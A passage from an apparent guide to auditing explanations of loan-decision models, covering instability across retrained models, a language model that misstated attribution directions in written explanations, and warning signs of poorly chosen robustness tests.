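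The auditor should also record the model version, because all of these tests hold the model fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulated 10,000 loan applications and trained 25 models on correlated data. Of the 6,602 applicants denied a loan, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on the model. Five of the eight attributes were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, so some of these differences may be swaps between similar attributes. Even so, an explanation that passes every test on one version may change when the bank retrains the model.

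If applicants receive a written explanation, the auditor has to test the text as well as the attributions. Pratama and Tseng used a small language model to turn attributions into sentences. In the case they audited, the attributions for age, income and loan purpose all lowered the applicant's predicted risk, but the model wrote that all three raised it. It also left out the loan size, which had by far the largest attribution. The model always produced the same text for the same prompt, so repeating the run would not have revealed these mistakes.

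### Signs of a badly chosen test

- The largest change comes from an attribute that the question is not about. In the joint test, fixing the flag lowers the result from 0.89 to 0.25.
- The result depends on a limit that nobody can justify. In the cylinder, widening the range of debt from ±2 to ±3 raises the result by half.
- The worst input describes an impossible applicant, such as one with negative debt.
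- The filter discards nearly everything, or keeps far more inputs for one group than for another.
- Running the explainer again on the unchanged input moves the explanation about as far as the test does.
- More random draws, or a different random seed, change which explainer looks more stable.
- The auditor reports sensitivity without any measure of faithfulness.
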